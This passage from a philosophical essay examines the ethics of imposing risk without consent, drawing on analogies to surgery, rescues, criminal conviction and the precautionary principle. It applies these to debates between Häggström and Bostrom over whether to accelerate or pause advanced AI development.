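A surgical patient normally agrees to the operation and is the one who benefits if it succeeds, so Bostrom's analogy with surgery doesn't show that anyone may make this choice for the whole world. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies release models that might be catastrophically dangerous without asking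 the people they put at risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He also expects most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his prediction is a reason to ask people what they want before relying on a calculation of their life expectancy.

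People can object to a risk because they haven't consented to it, without demanding certainty. Someone may agree to an operation with a 50% risk of death and refuse one with a 0.1% risk. But a project affecting everyone can't go ahead if each person has a veto, since even one objector in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. A veto would also let objectors impose the delay on everyone else, including people who may die waiting.

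Häggström agrees that individual vetoes would stop technological progress, but he cites Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto isn't really informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. He therefore asks for democratic consent from a well-informed public, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests a solid majority of the world's population. This would give people a fairer say, but a majority could still impose a risk on a minority, and future generations would have no vote.

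People also need to know whether they are consenting to one risk or to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new AI model separately. If each release had a 2% chance of causing human extinction, the chance that at least one of 35 releases would do so is just over 50%.

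When people can't consent to a risk beforehand, whoever imposes it can compensate them for some of the harm. Tenenbaum thinks that someone who rarely brings a dog to work would owe an injured colleague an apology or compensation, even though the accident was excusable. A rescue team could pay for a fence it destroys on the way to the crew. But compensation is least able to replace consent when the possible harm is greatest. The team can't compensate a hiker it has killed, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

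Sometimes the objection is that some people get no chance. Tenenbaum imagines three people drowning in one bay and three in another. A boat can reach only one bay in time, with a 97% chance of success on the left and 98% on the right. He thinks the rescuer may toss a coin to give each group a fair chance. This lowers the average number of people saved by only 0.015 and gives the people on the left a 48.5% chance of survival instead of none. Fairness doesn't justify a team taking a road with a 95% chance of success to reach a crew when another road offers 97%, because both roads lead to the same people.

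### Convicting people without certainty

Criminal courts convict people without being certain of their guilt. In many countries, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court that minimises expected harm should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

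Tenenbaum points out that a system of criminal punishment will almost certainly punish some innocent people, yet it seems permissible to have one. But it would not be permissible to replace it with a system that made fewer mistakes overall but required us to punish Jane, who is almost certainly innocent. The first system exposes people in general to a small risk, while the second sacrifices a particular person to benefit others.

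But a high probability isn't always enough for a conviction. In one kind of case that legal philosophers discuss, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while the other hides. A camera records the attack, but nobody can tell from the film who is who. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% threshold. Yet most people think a court shouldn't convict a prisoner on this evidence alone, though it might convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right only 95% of the time.

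Raising the threshold to 99.9% wouldn't remove the problem, because there could have been 1,000 prisoners, only one of whom hid. A common explanation is that the evidence against a prisoner would be the same if he were the one who hid, whereas an eyewitness would probably have testified differently. On this account, people who object to punishing him want evidence that depends on what he did. Their concern is closer to fairness than to certainty, since requiring such evidence protects innocent people from punishment for what others in a group have done.

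The rescue team isn't blaming or punishing anyone, so this objection doesn't prevent it from relying on statistics. It can use general survival rates to estimate how long the crew will live, as long as those rates are the best evidence it has.

### The precautionary principle

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. Governments therefore don't have to prove that damage will occur before they try to prevent it.

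Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. Häggström argues that AI developers, for example, should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. This sets a higher threshold, and it would require certainty if developers had to prove that there is no risk at all.

The main reply is that waiting also imposes risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, if applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Under it, the rescue team could neither leave now, because the attempt may fail, nor wait, because the crew may die. People overlook this when they apply the principle only to the danger they already have in mind.

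In a 2026 paper, Bostrom makes the same reply in more detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and many of them might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner. A pause could also move AI development to military programmes or less cooperative countries. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, progress after the pause could be dangerously sudden. And a temporary pause could become permanent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, as in the procrastination paradox. These are only possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. But they mean that someone who favours a pause can't assume it is the safe option.

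The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. He recommends maximin, which judges options by their worst outcomes, only when three conditions hold: there are no reliable probabilities, the decision makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. The rescue team's situation doesn't meet the first condition, because the team has a usable estimate of its chances.

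The case for applying Gardiner's principle to superintelligence is stronger on the assumptions of Bostrom's 2003 paper than on those of his 2026 paper. If all future people count and waiting is safe, a 50-year delay gives up almost nothing. But if only people alive today count, most of them would die during the delay and miss the benefit they were waiting for.
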